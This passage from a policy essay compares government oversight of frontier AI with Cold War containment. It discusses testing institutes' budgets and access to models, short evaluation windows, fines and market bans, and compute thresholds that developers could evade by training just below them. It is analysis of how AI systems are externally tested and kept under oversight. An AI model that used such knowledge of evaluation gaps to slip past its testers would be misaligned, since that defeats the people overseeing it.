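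Britain is the best evidence that means can grow. Its institute started in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the EU office's funding, and had about 250 staff two years later. It could pay above ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The money helped a great deal, but so did the freedom in how to spend it, which a larger budget would not have given the EU office.

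Britain also shows that funding does not guarantee access to models. The institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Yet Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute would not get new models from either company. The White House had reportedly asked both to hold them back until American officials had reviewed them.

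In October Britain announced that its testers were again working on the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on the need to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement can be when a country is "reliant on someone else's technology". Increasing the institute's budget would not have ended that dependence.

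The American centre has the opposite problem. It is close to the companies but has very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says two former officials described a request that the centre report informally to a White House office. Critics also fear that White House officials might soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring it more prominence and funding. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, argues that any common effort on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise.

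Outside testers also run short of time with a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A larger budget only partly makes up for this. It can pay for more testers, but building a test, running it, finding the fault and running it again still have to happen in order. Longer access might delay a release, so developers have a reason to refuse it.

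*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that constraints on time and resources "may be the most significant barrier" to rigorous assessment, which lends some support both to expanding means and to trimming commitments. Outside assessors usually have a fraction of the developers' computing power, staff and specialised tools, and money would help with all three. Depth of access matters too. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), tests that look only at a model's outputs tend to miss risks, though developers may have security reasons for keeping outsiders away from its inner workings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit testing organisation, piloted the first assessment from inside a developer in March 2026.

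The symmetrical strategists' premise therefore holds only partly for oversight. A government can probably double its testing staff in two or three years if it changes its pay and hiring rules as well as its budget. It can get access much faster by passing a law, but only to companies within its jurisdiction.

### Who gains when an overseer gives ground

Nitze's committee opposed isolation because the Soviet Union would acquire whatever the United States gave up, so the balance would shift by twice the amount lost. When a government stops checking a company within its borders, no rival takes over the territory. The company still pays taxes and obeys other laws, and legislators can restore the checks later. This seems to make trimming commitments much safer for an overseer than it was for Truman.

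But competitors may take advantage of the change. Suppose two developers each spend $20 million a year on safety checks and the government stops requiring them. If only one developer stops, it has $20 million more a year to spend on winning customers, and the other may have to stop as well. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry among AI companies is already making them cut corners on safety and security. In this case the overseer's retreat strengthens the least careful company against the others, which is a weaker form of the effect the committee feared.

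A government that drops a reporting requirement also loses information, and may not learn about the problems that would justify restoring the requirement. Despite Soviet secrecy, American intelligence could estimate the number of Soviet divisions without Moscow's consent. AI overseers, however, depend on developers for access to models, and they also recruit staff from them. Britain's institute hired senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI, and the EU office hired one from Google.

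In some respects the companies resemble Eisenhower's allies more than his adversary. They supply much of what the overseer needs, as European and South Korean governments supplied soldiers, and some of them want oversight to work. OpenAI, for example, asked Washington to give the American centre more money and support.

Relying on the companies in this way has risks, as relying on the shah of Iran did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. In the Cold War, by contrast, Stalin did not choose the analysts who counted his divisions. An overseer that cuts its own testing to save money will rely more on such assessors, so it ought to keep enough staff to check their work.

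The committee's argument fits much better if the rival is another country. Dodge and Hochberg fear that the United States would restrain itself while China pulled ahead. In 1950 such a fear was a reason to keep commitments, because abandoning an ally would have helped the Soviet Union. In AI policy people usually cite it as a reason to give up commitments, arguing that regulation at home slows American companies and helps China. The effect depends on the rule. A month's delay before each release might matter in a close race, but an annual audit of a company's paperwork would hardly affect it.

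### A fine smaller than the prize

The EU can fine a model developer with sales of $20 billion at most $600 million. That would usually deter a developer that hoped to save a few million on safety checks. But if the developer expects to earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a risky model three months ahead of its competitors, it comes out $400 million ahead even if the fine is certain.

The EU can also make a provider restrict or withdraw a model. If withdrawal cost the same developer $3 billion in sales, a chance of withdrawal above one in three would deter it. But withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that use the model. If they would lose $2 billion and officials thought the model would otherwise do $500 million of harm, the developer could reasonably expect officials to leave it on the market. The threat would then lose credibility for much the same reason as the threat to bomb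 China over Jinmen and Mazu, since carrying it out would do more harm than giving up what it protected.

However, a regulator can fine one company as a warning to the others, while Dulles could not demonstrate massive retaliation without starting a nuclear war. A regulator can also punish in small steps. Stopping the developer from signing up new customers for a month might cost it $250 million without affecting existing users. William Kaufmann wanted punishments in proportion to the offence in 1954, but the United States would have needed far larger armies to carry them out, whereas a regulator needs lawyers and a good case.

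The EU's AI Office has little enforcement record to judge yet. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the general-purpose duties had applied to new models for a year before the office could enforce them, and that providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. Forkast, a trade site that mixes reporting with a lot of speculation, says the office issued no fines in its first 32 days but sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. A month without fines proves little, but if there are still none after two or three years, developers may conclude that fines are unlikely.

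In June 2026 the American government used something close to a market ban when it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from them. So a government can cut a leading model off from a large market at short notice. But this was an export control, not a penalty for breaking a safety rule, and it affected customers abroad. Banning the same models for American businesses would better test whether developers should fear a market ban.

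### Korea and the exempt model

Most oversight bodies cannot examine every model, so they have to exempt some, as Illinois does with models below its threshold of 10^26 training operations. The Joint Chiefs also had a sensible reason for ranking Korea low in 1947, but that reason did not apply to an attack on South Korea alone.

A computing threshold helps identify the models likely to be most capable, but officials still have to decide what to do if a model below the line helps someone carry out an attack. The chances of this are hard to judge. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched some leading American models, and by outside estimates its training took well under 10^26 operations. A fixed line can also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10^26 operations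 today would need only 10^26 in two years and would no longer be covered.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that Kennan was right to concentrate on a few industrial centres. A small staff that tried to watch every model would do it badly. New dangers are also likely to appear first in the largest models, so testers who study those may know what to look for when smaller ones catch up. A statutory threshold might even be easier to correct than a military plan, because legislators can change a number without having to move troops.

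Developers will respond to where the limit is set, though. Stalin and Kim Il Sung may have paid little attention to Acheson's perimeter, but companies have lawyers who read statutes closely, and a company that wants to avoid an audit can train a model just below the limit.

Truman could change his mind in June 1950 because he still had aircraft, ships and four weak divisions in Japan. An AI overseer's equivalent would be the legal power to demand information about any model after a serious incident, and a few unassigned testers who could examine it. Keeping those testers free would look wasteful in most years, and an agency short of money would probably cut them first.

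### Whether there is time to change course

Most of the strategies Gaddis described lasted two to eight years. When a government chose badly, the country usually survived long enough for the next government to correct the mistake. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 about four months later, in September. At that pace, it would release nine generations of models in three years.

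Legislation moves much more slowly. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028, by which time there may have been four more generations of models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that governments took about 25 years after nuclear weapons appeared to negotiate a non-proliferation treaty and bring it into force. Truman's government moved much faster, approving the programmes of NSC-68 eight months after he received the report, but only because there was a war.

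Some writers doubt that AI's effects will arrive as quickly as new models do. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries take years or decades to absorb general-purpose technologies such as electricity. If he is right, overseers will have more time than the pace of model releases suggests. His argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about jobs and industry, because one capable group with one model may be enough to carry out an attack.

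The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest period is a long stretch of uncertainty before *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Governments might misjudge one another during that time, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks a fast race is dangerous because companies will neglect precautions. Even if Kreps is right about relations between states, a domestic overseer still needs time to test each model before the next one appears.

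Alternating between large budgets and neglect would also damage AI oversight in a way it did not damage defence. Eisenhower could cut Truman's army and still use the uranium and plutonium plants Truman had approved. An oversight body's main asset is its staff, who can leave for better-paid jobs within weeks, and a later budget increase will not bring them all back. Britain's experience between September and October 2026 suggests that governments can quickly reverse a decision about access, but they have not shown that they can quickly rebuild a lost team of specialists. A modest budget that lasts is therefore likely to do more than a large one that alternates with neglect, which is closer to Eisenhower's reasoning than to Nitze's.

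### An end point

In the Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis describes containment as having "term limits", because it was supposed to expire once the Soviet Union had changed its fundamental character. Democrats and Republicans shared that goal, and he thinks American foreign policy has lacked a comparable consensus since.

Governments that oversee AI have not agreed on anything similar. The White House statement on its new AI task force emphasises continued American leadership. Narayan wants Britain to be one of the hardest countries to attack with AI, while the EU's law also protects fundamental rights. A testing programme could serve all three aims for a while, but the governments would disagree about when it had done enough.

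Some of the work Hatz reviews proposes *affirmative safety*, an idea from nuclear power under which developers must show that they keep certain risks below limits set in advance. A government could then relax its checks on a type of system that had met the standard for several years, which is one possible end point for oversight. But developers keep building new systems, and regulators still inspect nuclear power stations decades after the industry began, so it is more realistic to expect permanent oversight, like crash tests for cars. Kennan could ask Americans to be patient because he hoped the Soviet system would change in ten or fifteen years. Legislators who vote for AI oversight will have to fund it without an expected end date.
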